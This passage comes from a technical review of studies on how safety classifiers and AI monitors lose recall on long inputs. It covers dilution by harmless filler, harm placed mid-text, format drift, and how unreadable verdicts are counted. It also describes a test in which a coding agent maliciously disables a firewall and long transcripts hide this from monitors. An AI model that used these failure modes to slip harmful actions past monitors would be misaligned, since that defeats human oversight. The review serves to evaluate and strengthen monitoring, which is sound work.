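Few of these studies used long inputs, where examples may have different effects. In the Austrian study, five examples gave much worse results than three on one part of the grading for the longer type of essay, but better results for the shorter type. Transcripts are far longer than essays. At Claude Haiku 5.5's list prices, checking a 50,000-token transcript costs half a cent. Adding four complete transcripts of that length as examples would raise the cost to 12.5 cents, 25 times as much, unless the provider discounts repeated text. Examples for a transcript monitor will usually have to be excerpts.

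An operator can measure the effect of examples by running the monitor with 0, 4, 16 and 64 of them, on both short and long inputs, and recording recall and the false-positive rate. All eight conditions should use the same written rules and the same harmful passages, with harmless material added around them to make the long inputs. The examples should come from cases outside the test, in shuffled order and with the same mix of labels at every set size. Repeating the test with several random sets of examples reduces the chance that one unusually good or bad set skews the results.

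With 200 harmful cases and a recall of 90%, chance alone can move the measured recall by about four points either way. Measuring a false-positive rate near 1% takes about 2,000 harmless cases, which would produce only about 20 false alarms.

The operator should then adjust the threshold in each condition until the false-positive rates match, and compare recall again. If 16 examples raise recall at the original threshold but not at matched false-positive rates, they have only made the monitor more likely to flag inputs, and lowering the threshold would do the same without the extra tokens. If recall at matched rates improves on short inputs but falls on long ones, the operator can use the examples for short inputs and only the written rules for long ones.

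## Do small safety classifiers miss more in longer text?

A guard model is a small language model fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe. Developers train and test most guard models on short texts, such as a single question or reply. In the most thorough test so far, guard models caught on average 73% of harmful passages in short texts and 23% in very long ones.

### How far recall falls

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took harmful and harmless passages from 17 safety benchmarks. Some were requests to a chatbot and others were its replies. They padded each passage with Wikipedia text to a total length of between 256 and 32,768 words, and varied the passage's position from start to end. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of the shortest texts and 0.3% of the longest.

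They tested 13 open guard models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Two of these can also label a text "controversial", which Chen and colleagues counted as unsafe in one set of results and as safe in another, so there are 15 sets of results in all. At each length, the guards had 2,200 harmful texts to catch. The table shows the share they flagged:

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
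|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| Average of all 15 results | 73% | 61% | 44% | 31% | 23% |

WildGuard went from catching 1,900 of the 2,200 harmful texts to catching two. On average, recall fell by 50 points, and more than half of that drop had occurred by 4,096 words (about 5,500 tokens).

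The share of harmless texts that the guards correctly passed as safe changed much less on average. Chen and colleagues report a fall of 1.3 points, but the figures in their table average to a rise of 1.3 points. Individual guards ranged from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 17. The four whose scores fell were also the ones that most often gave verdicts a program couldn't read, and those verdicts counted as errors.

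Chen and colleagues also say that recall falls steadily with length in every set of results, which is true of the average but not of three of the guards. NemotronGuardV2 caught 17% of harmful texts at 4,096 words and 25% at 32,768. NemotronGuardV3 and Llama Guard 4 also improved slightly between the two longest lengths, though all three still did far worse than on short texts.

The choice of filler could have exaggerated the losses. Chen and colleagues ran several guards over the Wikipedia text first and threw out any piece that even one of them flagged, so what remained may have looked unusually safe. But recall also fell with other kinds of filler. They repeated the test on six guards with three new kinds:

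| Filler | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Computer code | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% |

These samples were much smaller, with only about 50 harmful passages per length for each kind of filler, so the differences between the rows are less certain than the declines. All the texts are also artificial. In a real conversation, the text around a harmful request is usually related to it, which could make the request easier or harder to recognise.

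### Is it dilution or length?

To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues filled texts of the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, leaving no harmless text to dilute it. Average recall, counting each of the 13 guards once, fell by 18 points, from 85% to 68%. With harmless filler, it fell by 51 points, from 76% to 25%. Removing the harmless text therefore eliminated roughly two thirds of the loss.

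Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the drop in recall. This is probably right, but filling a text with copies of the harmful passage also gives the guard many chances to detect it and puts it throughout the text, including at both ends. In the main test, recall for requests in 16,384-word texts was 31 points lower when the passage was somewhere in the middle than when it was at either end. At 256 words, the gap was 7 points. Part of the apparent effect of dilution may therefore come from the guard missing harm in the middle of long texts.

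The 18-point loss is also uneven across the guards. When Chen and colleagues looked inside six of them, they found no sign that copies of the harmful passage became harder to detect as the text grew. If recall on those six didn't fall at all, the other seven must have lost about 33 points on average. Length itself may therefore seriously reduce recall for some guards, even when everything in the text is harmful.

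One reason may be that some inputs exceeded the guards' context windows. The test measured length in words, and its longest texts, at 32,768 words, were roughly 44,000 tokens. Google built ShieldGemma-9B on Gemma 2, which has a context length of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 words (*Gemma 2*, 2024). ShieldGemma labeled every text safe at the two longest lengths. WildGuard's base model, Mistral 7B, has a window of about 32,000 tokens, so the longest texts exceeded that too.

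But these window limits can't explain most of the decline. At 4,096 words, which fit in both models' windows, ShieldGemma's recall had already fallen from 41% to 7% and WildGuard's from 86% to 14%.

### Even one harmless document changes verdicts

Many chatbots look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these documents affect guards by giving five models 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia extracts. The models were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, prompted to act as guards.

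The extracts changed an average of 10.9% of the guards' verdicts on the questions, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The share of harmful questions that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of the questions. When the guards judged chatbots' answers instead, the extracts changed 8.4% of verdicts. She and colleagues checked 150 of those changes by hand and judged that 64% were for the worse.

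Most of the changes appeared with one extract, and using up to ten added few more. This doesn't fit well with a simple dilution explanation, in which each extra document should make the question harder to detect. She and colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. They suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic text with safety, or that added complexity makes them default to "safe".

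The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In *LongGuard*, even the 256-word texts contained harmless filler, and recall on them was already 9 points lower than on texts of the same length filled with copies. She and colleagues found a similar 7-point rise in misses, although they tested different guards. Adding any harmless text may cause an early loss, followed by a gradual one that becomes large only over thousands of words. Ten extracts may be too few to show the second loss clearly. She and colleagues also combined the documents and the question using a standard template, which may have helped the guards tell the documents from the question.

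The studies conflict on whether related text is more distracting than unrelated text. In *LongGuard*, recall was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the harmful passage. Chen et al. think related text may keep the guard sensitive to the risk. She et al. found that related documents generally changed slightly more verdicts than random ones, though this varied by model. Both effects are small compared with that of adding long filler at all.

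### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues examined six guards with 7 or 8 billion parameters to find out how dilution leads to misses. A guard produces its verdict from the last token of its input, so they measured how much of that token's attention went to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share shrank by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard.

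This loss is much smaller than the roughly 50-fold loss in the softmax example, where only one token was relevant. With 20 relevant tokens, their combined weight in that example would fall about fivefold, from 0.97 to 0.20. That closely matches the measured range, but partly by coincidence, because the measurements average over many heads that pay little attention to the passage at any length.

Each guard computes one score for "unsafe" and another for "safe", and its verdict is whichever is higher. As harmful texts got longer, the margin by which "unsafe" outscored "safe" shrank in all six guards, and in several, "safe" often scored higher. When the filler was copies of the harmful passage, the passage's share of attention rose with length, and the scores showed no general shift towards "safe".

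A moderate loss of attention can cause a large loss of recall because each verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe". If "unsafe" leads by a small margin on many short texts, a small shift in the scores can change all of those verdicts. Average recall for these six guards fell from 79% to 29%.

Attention, scores and recall also moved together after Chen and colleagues adjusted for text length. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, they found a correlation of 0.65 between attention and scores, and 0.83 between scores and recall. They note that this doesn't prove a causal chain. The 48 points also come from only six guards, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between guards that hold at every length, such as one guard having both higher scores and higher recall.

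The researchers also ran a more direct test by hiding parts of the text from the guards. In texts of 8,192 words or more, the six guards caught 47.8% of harmful texts when they could attend to everything. Recall rose to 70.2% when the researchers hid the filler and left only the harmful passage and the guard's usual instructions. It fell to 24.0% when they instead hid the passage and left the same amount of filler, so shortening the visible text helped only if the harmful part remained.

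The exact numbers need some caution. In the main results, the same six guards caught an average of 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768. To average 47.8% over all three lengths, they would have had to catch about 75% at 8,192 words, but they caught only 53% even at 4,096. This test must have used a different sample or scoring method. The guards also flagged about a quarter of the texts (24%) when nothing harmful was visible, so some of the flags in the other two conditions may have had nothing to do with the harmful passage.

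Hiding the filler worked better here than for Du and colleagues, whose models still lost much of their accuracy at arithmetic and programming when they couldn't attend to any of the added tokens. A passage's distance from the end of the prompt may matter less for recognising harmful text than for working through a problem.

Finally, Chen and colleagues tried strengthening the guards' attention to the harmful passage. They selected the 5% of attention heads that focused on such passages most consistently and multiplied those heads' attention to the passage by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. The selected heads evidently help the guard detect harm, but the gain is small compared with the 50 points that the six guards lost. An operator couldn't use this method because it requires knowing where the harmful passage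 is.

Training a model as a guard doesn't seem to have caused the problem. Compared with the general models they came from, the guards concentrated more of their attention to the harmful passage in a few heads, and these heads attended to it more strongly at the longest length. The training strengthened abilities the general models already had, but not enough to make up for so much harmless text.

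### Can general models pick out the harmful sentences?

An operator can also ask an ordinary small model to find harmful text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt contained a numbered list of harmful and harmless sentences, mostly from social media, and asked the model for the numbers of the harmful ones. The main tests used prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and some tests of Qwen and Mistral went up to 30,000.

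When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, all three models found fewer of the harmful sentences. Precision also fell, but this is weaker evidence of dilution because precision falls anyway when harmful sentences become rarer.

Recall in long prompts was also lower than when the models classified each sentence separately, partly because they flagged single sentences too readily. Given one sentence at a time, Llama flagged 71% of the sentences in a hate-speech dataset, of which only 38% were hateful, and so caught 89% of the hateful ones. In a long list, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences, but often the wrong ones. Flagging fewer sentences lowers recall even without dilution.

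This result is less worrying for a monitor that only has to decide whether a text contains any harm, because a model that flags the wrong sentence in a harmful text still gives the right overall verdict. However, harmful sentences made up at least 5% of these prompts, compared with well under 1% of the longest texts in *LongGuard*, so a monitor looking for one bad passage has a harder task.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that, in prompts of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences were near the beginning and worst when they were near the end, rather than in the middle. A test that always puts the harmful passage in the same place could therefore give a misleading result.

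### When the whole prompt is harmful

Dilution shouldn't matter much when a long text is harmful from beginning to end. But *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) found that kNNGuard, an inexpensive method that needs no training, did badly on such texts. The method stores a language model's internal activations for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden example prompts. When a new prompt arrives, it finds the stored examples with the most similar activations and scores the prompt by how many of them are forbidden.

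Ronchetti tested the method with two models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike recall, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a guard can't lose points just by becoming more lenient. Using the activations alone, the scores on a content-moderation dataset were:

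| Model | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |

On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the Gemma version was barely better than guessing, even though the signs of harm weren't hard to find. KNNGuard's second component, a small text encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens, scored 0.811 and 0.758 on the same prompts in the two set-ups. When Ronchetti scored the beginning, middle and end of the long prompts separately, each part gave an AUROC above 0.8.

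The main trouble was the stored examples, which were all short. A model's activations change with the length of the prompt, so a long prompt may resemble none of the short examples, whatever it is about. Ronchetti replaced them with examples of more than 512 tokens and then tried reading the activations at every 256th token instead of only at the end, averaging the two highest scores. The results for long prompts, averaged over the two models, were:

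| What the guard compares | Stored examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | Short | 0.554 |
| Activations at the last token | Long | 0.722 |
| Activations at every 256th token | Long | 0.828 |
| First 256 tokens, read by the small encoder | Short | 0.785 |
| First 256 tokens, read by the small encoder | Long | 0.894 |

Changing the examples recovered much of the loss, even though the prompts were just as long and contained the same harmful content. Reading at several points brought a further gain, which Ronchetti attributes to dilution, because a single reading at the end has to represent thousands of tokens. But these prompts were harmful throughout, so the gain may also come from having several chances to detect the same harm.

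The small encoder did best, even though it did not process most of each prompt. It succeeded only because the harm was already visible in the first 256 tokens. In a second test, which required judging whether an answer at the end of the prompt agreed with a passage, the encoder never did much better than guessing.

The activations' score also dropped most in that second test, from about 0.99 on short inputs to 0.56 on long ones. Using stored examples of a similar length raised the long-input score only to 0.61. However, the dataset combines six sources, ranging from general questions to financial reports, and the short stored examples all came from one of them. The long inputs may therefore have differed from those examples in subject and difficulty as well as length.

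The audit covers only two models, prompts of up to about 6,500 tokens and at most 300 test prompts per length group. Even so, it identifies a cause that *LongGuard*'s tests can't isolate. A guard trained only on short examples of harm may do badly on long texts, even when they contain plenty of harm.

### Does a larger guard miss less?

Size doesn't predict how much recall the guards in *LongGuard* lose on longer text. The largest, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, lost the least, and the smallest, the 4-billion-parameter NemotronReasoning, lost 63 points. The models in between follow no clear order. The two 7B models lost 42 and 86 points, the 8B models lost between 39 and 66, and the 12B model lost 48.

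Four of the guards are built on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so they are the same size but had different safety training. At 4,096 words, NemotronGuardV2 caught 17% of harmful texts, Llama Guard 3 caught 26%, NemotronGuardV3 caught 37% and GuardReasoner caught 63%. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which may have helped. But NemotronReasoning also explains its verdicts, and it caught only 24% at that length.

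The number of points lost can also be misleading. ShieldGemma-9B and PolyGuard-7B each lost between 41 and 42 points. At the longest length, PolyGuard still caught half of the harmful texts, but ShieldGemma, which had started at only 41%, caught none.

Chen and colleagues tested no guard with more than 20 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether small guards are affected more than large ones. The study by She and colleagues includes one comparison within a model family. When judging chatbots' answers, gpt-oss-20b changed about 15% of its verdicts with the harmless documents in its context, the most of the five models. The larger gpt-oss-120b changed fewer, but so did the three Llama Guards, which have only 8 to 12 billion parameters.

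The guards that kept the most recall on long texts also had high false-positive rates. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless texts at every length shown, and PolyGuard 33% at 256 words and 22% at 32,768. Some of the harmless passages came from benchmarks that deliberately include innocent but dangerous-sounding requests, so these rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. A service in which only one text in a thousand is harmful would still need much lower rates.

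A guard's results on short texts are a poor guide to its results on long ones. At 256 words, WildGuard-7B caught slightly more harmful texts than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with a similar false-positive rate. An operator who saw only those results could reasonably pick WildGuard because it is smaller and cheaper. It would then miss about six out of seven harmful passages in 4,096-word texts.

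## When do long prompts break the answer format?

A program has to read a monitor's answer, so a monitor can detect harm and still report nothing usable. It may write an essay instead of a verdict, or reach its length limit before giving one. Format drift is this tendency to stop answering in the required form. On very long texts, it badly affected a few guard models, while most kept giving readable answers even as they missed more harm.

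### How a program reads a verdict

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses code called a parser to find the verdict in a model's answer. The parser tries six patterns in order, from "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT" in a box to either word anywhere in the text. If nothing matches, it records the verdict as undefined.

Lenient parsers recover more answers but can misread them. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge marked a small model's quiz answers, and the parser reported 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The parser had searched for "CORRECT" first, which also matches "INCORRECT". A parser for a monitor that answers "safe" or "unsafe" could have the same bug, and the monitor would then appear never to flag anything.

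Strict parsers can reject correct answers. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked Gemma 2 9B to answer school maths problems in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. Gemma solved 88.4% of them, but the parser couldn't read any of the answers because Gemma had wrapped each one in the marks that display text as code. The much larger GPT-4o did the same. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore reports both how often each judge follows the format exactly and how often a parser can recover a verdict at all.

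Very small models often break the answer format even on short prompts. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a parser couldn't read 98% of EuroLLM 1.7B's answers to one multiple-choice science test, but could read all of the 9B version's. Larger models don't always do better, though. On a harder test, the parser couldn't read 26% of the answers from Llama 3's 1B model and 47% of those from its 3B model.

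### Do long prompts make it worse?

In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) compared prompts containing 8 worked examples with prompts containing 250 or 400 on three academic tests. GPT-4.1 did worse with the longer prompts. The instructions required every response to end with "Answer:" and the final answer, and GPT-4.1 failed to follow this format more often when given more examples. Honda and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance to these errors, but they don't report how many there were.

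They also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tried replacing the long list of examples with a "cheat sheet", a short summary of what the examples teach, followed by two examples to show the format:

| Test | 8 examples | 250 or 400 examples | Cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 86.3% | 82.3% | 88.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.5% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.1% | 56.7% | 60.4% |

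Only the MATH500 score fell noticeably, and that test had just 100 questions. Neither model is small, so the study shows that long prompts can cause format errors, but not that small models are especially prone to them.

Format errors don't explain every trend in the demonstration studies. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), Bertsch and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with and without a restriction that allowed only valid labels. Scores were lower without the restriction, but as the number of examples grew, they changed in much the same way with or without it.

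The best evidence for safety classifiers comes from the *LongGuard* tests by Chen and colleagues. At 32,768 words, the parser couldn't read 39.7% of WildGuard-7B's answers or 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3-8B's. The rates for NemotronGuardV2-8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b were 7.5% and 6.5%, and the other eleven sets of results were below 0.3%. Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model as NemotronGuardV3, gave no unreadable answers but still missed 85% of the harmful texts. One 8B guard gave unreadable answers 88% of the time when the text it was checking was itself full of demonstrations.

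The longest texts exceeded WildGuard's context window, which may explain some of its failures, but its answers probably started becoming unreadable at much shorter lengths. At 4,096 words, WildGuard was scored as flagging 34% of harmless texts and only 14% of harmful ones. It is unlikely to have classified a larger share of the harmless texts as harmful, so many of the flags on harmless texts were probably unreadable answers counted as errors.

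### What should an unreadable verdict count as?

Suppose a monitor's verdicts are unreadable for 36% of harmful transcripts and 36% of harmless ones. If the operator's program treats unreadable verdicts as "safe", recall can't exceed 64%, even if every readable verdict is correct. If the program treats them as "unsafe", the monitor flags at least 36% of harmless transcripts.

For a more realistic case, take a monitor whose readable verdicts have 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and give it 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful:

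| Unreadable verdicts count as | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful transcripts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 57.6% | 1.3% | 58 | 1,279 |
| Unsafe | 93.6% | 37.3% | 94 | 37,243 |

The first default produces fewer false alarms, but its failures are hard to notice. The second catches more harm but flags more cases than reviewers can handle. The operator could instead pass the 36,000 cases with unreadable answers to a stronger model. If each transcript had 50,000 tokens, that would cost $14,400 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price, compared with $500 for having Claude Haiku 5.5 read all 100,000 transcripts.

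Researchers also have to decide how to count unreadable answers when they score a model, and their choice can change what the results seem to show. Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable answer as wrong, which made it a miss if the text was harmful and a false alarm if the text was harmless. An operator can't copy this rule, because it requires knowing the right answer.

WildGuard's published scores allow a rough reconstruction of what happened at 32,768 words. There were 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless texts, so 39.7% unreadable means about 1,509 answers. WildGuard was scored as flagging 689 harmless texts but only two harmful ones. A guard that flags almost nothing harmful would hardly flag hundreds of harmless texts, so nearly all of the 689 were probably unreadable. That leaves about 820 unreadable answers on harmful texts. The same answers then give very different results under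 different rules:

| Unreadable answers count as | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors (the published rule) | 0.1% | 43% |
| Safe | 0.1% | about 0% |
| Unsafe | 37% | 43% |
| Nothing (left out) | 0.1% | about 0% |

WildGuard seems unable to detect harmful texts under the second rule, and seems to flag harmful and harmless texts alike under the third. Besides giving unreadable answers, it gave a readable "safe" verdict on roughly 63% of the harmful texts.

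Leaving out unreadable answers is reasonable when there are few of them. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) does this and justifies it by reporting that fewer than 3% of each judge's answers were unreadable, with similar rates across the conditions it compares. With 36% unreadable, leaving them out would still make the monitor in the earlier example appear to have 90% recall, although it caught only 58 of the 100 harmful transcripts.

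### When the judge refuses

Some models decline to judge harmful material, which is the material a monitor most needs to read. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the safety filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped it from judging 34 of 800 items, so a person labelled them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that its Claude judge refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer was. Its report had still shown an average for the category without indicating that it covered only four questions.

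*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether judges give the same verdict when the prompt is reworded, counts refusals separately from malformed answers. If a refusal counted as an ordinary verdict, a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent. But dropping refusals means scoring different judges on different items. For a monitor, a refusal may also be a sign of harm, because it often comes from a filter that reacts to harmful content. This is a good reason to send refused cases to a person instead of passing them as safe.

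### Does forcing the format cost accuracy?

Constrained decoding prevents most unreadable answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. If a monitor gives "safe" 30%, "unsafe" 10% and all other tokens 60%, the constraint changes the first two to 75% and 25%. The program always gets a verdict, but "safe" is still three times as likely as "unsafe", so the constraint can't correct a monitor that has missed harm. It also hides the 60%, which the operator might have recognized as a sign that something was wrong.

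*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that restricting a model's output to a format can't lower the probability of the right answer if the format allows that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. The paper's experiments on open models are consistent with this. On a letter puzzle, for example, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.1% when the software allowed only answers of the right length. However, the proof doesn't cover formats that change the reasoning, such as one that makes a model answer before reasoning.

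Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a less favourable result with three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. They solved short problems, with the prompt either asking for JSON or the software enforcing it:

| Result | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
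| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The share of usable right answers barely changed, because many of the right answers lost under the constraint had already been unreadable. Most of the unreadable answers became readable wrong ones. On true-or-false problems, which most resemble a monitor's verdict, usable right answers rose from 27% to 33%, which is still worse than guessing.

Enforcement did more harm in Ray's second test, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B filled in calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the errors were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

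*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Across five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 14 tasks, enforcing the format made every output valid. Llama 3.2 1B's content score rose from 0.77 to as much as 0.99. Such gains came partly from fixing formatting details, such as prices written as text instead of numbers. Even with the format enforced, Qwen3-0.6B left out the second half of a two-part request, and Llama 3.2 1B got full marks for an email that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

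Much of the accuracy loss may come from asking for a format at all. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Larger models weren't clearly less affected, since the request lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.8 for Qwen3-32B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap commercial model, did slightly better with enforced JSON than without it. But *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on difficult competition maths, so the loss may return when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. A long transcript could push a small monitor near its limit, but none of these experiments tested long inputs.

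The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and enforce the format only for the verdict. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating the two steps. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a parser couldn't read about 24% of one judge's verdicts because some explanations ran past 4,000 tokens and were cut off. Enforcing a valid verdict after the explanation reduced the unreadable share to about zero. The researchers also stop any repeat run in which more than 1% of verdicts are unreadable. Monitor operators could use the same rule as an alarm.

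### Other ways to get a usable verdict

An operator who can see a model's token probabilities can compare the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" directly instead of having the model write a verdict. This always produces a number, and the operator can set a threshold on it. But it fixes only the format, because dilution also shrank the gap between these scores in the *LongGuard* tests. A guard that reasons first also has to finish its reasoning before these scores mean much.

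If the probabilities aren't available, the operator can ask the model for a number. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) tested several answer formats on four labelling tasks, including toxic chat detection. Small models' answers had an average correlation with human labels of 0.51 when they gave a number from 0 to 1, and 0.27 when they chose between two labels. The comparison favours numbers somewhat, because two of the tasks had graded labels that a yes-or-no answer can't match.

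Retries help only if the next attempt is likely to differ from the last. If each attempt failed independently 36% of the time, three attempts would leave under 5% of verdicts unreadable. But a model set to give its most likely answer will usually repeat the failure, and it has to process the whole transcript again on every retry. When the unreadable answer does contain a judgement, asking a model to extract the verdict from that answer alone takes less compute. As Ray points out, retries also don't fix verdicts that are readable but wrong.

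There is little direct evidence on repeating the format instruction after the transcript. The nearest test is the cheat-sheet study, whose prompts placed two format examples just before each question and scored higher than the long prompts on MATH500. The cheat-sheet prompts were also far shorter, so the format examples may not be the reason for the higher scores. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, using eight format examples instead of two did not improve results.

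## Do models reading agent transcripts miss more as these grow?

Many models, including some of the largest, miss more as agent transcripts grow. These transcripts can be far longer than anything in the guard-model tests, and they mix a user's requests with commands, file contents and program output. The few studies that have measured how this affects monitors of different sizes have conflicting results.

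### Large models on very long transcripts

Monitoring benchmarks rarely contain transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, although real coding sessions often exceed 500,000. In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger tested three leading models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as monitors at more realistic lengths. They ran each monitor on transcripts in which a coding agent maliciously disables a firewall, then on the same transcripts with 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work added before each one.

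The monitors missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often in the long versions. The original transcripts stayed the same, so the added work must have caused the extra misses, though this test can't separate dilution from the other effects of length.

The ratios don't show which monitor was best, because one that missed almost nothing at first can have the largest ratio and still catch the most.

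Each monitor gave a yes-or-no verdict, using a prompt similar to one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They didn't measure the rate more precisely, and a monitor that flags 1.9% of harmless transcripts can catch harm more easily than one that flags 0.2%. They therefore trust comparisons of one model at different transcript lengths more than comparisons between models.

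False alarms can also change with length. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that six judges caught more errors when they reviewed more actions at once, but also rejected more error-free plans.

The monitors also missed some obvious cases. In a second test, Martin and Roger added a single, obviously harmful command to a harmless coding session. All three monitors did much worse when the session was long, and none of them caught every case.

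More reasoning usually raised recall, but Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning allowance when it had one, and extra reasoning didn't raise GPT-5.4's recall in the firewall test. Some changes to the prompt, such as periodic reminders, also recovered part of the lost recall.

The tests covered only harm that fits into a short stretch of a transcript. Martin and Roger expect that monitors could find it even harder to recognise harm that involves many separate steps, but they didn't measure this. The harmless material came from one author's sessions with Claude Code, so it covers a narrow range of work. All three monitors were large models, so the results show that large models can have this problem, but not whether small models' performance would have dropped more.

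### Three tiers of Gemini

The clearest sign that a cheap model can suffer more comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár and colleagues gave three tiers of Gemini 2.5 the same instructions for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The short requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long ones, the researchers combined a request with code from public repositories, which produced prompts close to the models' limit of about a million tokens. They built long harmless prompts in a similar way:

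| Model | Harmful requests missed, short | Harmful requests missed, long | False-positive rate, short | False-positive rate, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Flash Lite, the cheapest model, missed almost five times as large a share of harmful requests in long prompts as in short ones. The other two missed a slightly smaller share in the long prompts. The long prompts used a different set of harmful requests, which may have been a little easier to recognise, so this doesn't show that length helped those two models. If the requests were easier, the table understates how much length hurt Flash Lite.

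Flash Lite also raised fewer false alarms on long prompts, so it may have applied a stricter threshold for flagging them. That can explain only part of the increase in misses. We can assume that the model gives each prompt a score, and that the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow the same bell curves at both lengths. A threshold strict enough to cut false alarms from 0.7% to 0.2% would then have raised misses to about 22%, but Flash Lite missed 55%.

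Larger models did better only up to the middle tier. Pro missed about twice as many harmful requests as Flash at both lengths, although it wrongly flagged fewer innocent security questions. An operator who tested only Flash and Pro would have seen no reason to worry about length or to pay for the larger model. The long inputs were single prompts padded with code, so a monitor that handles them well may still struggle with agent transcripts.

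### Seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studied whether monitors notice when a service gives one customer another customer's data. If a user asks for their delivery address and the service replies with someone else's, the reply can look normal. Xu chose the data so that a monitor reading a single transcript could only guess, and the average score stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length.

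The informative version gave each monitor two runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed between them. If the reply changes too, it must depend on data the user shouldn't see. The prompt stated this rule. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes, so guessing gives 50%.

Xu then lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns by adding routine tool calls and results. The average score declined smoothly, but none of the seven models behaved like the average:

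| Models | Change from 2 to 64 turns |
|---|---|
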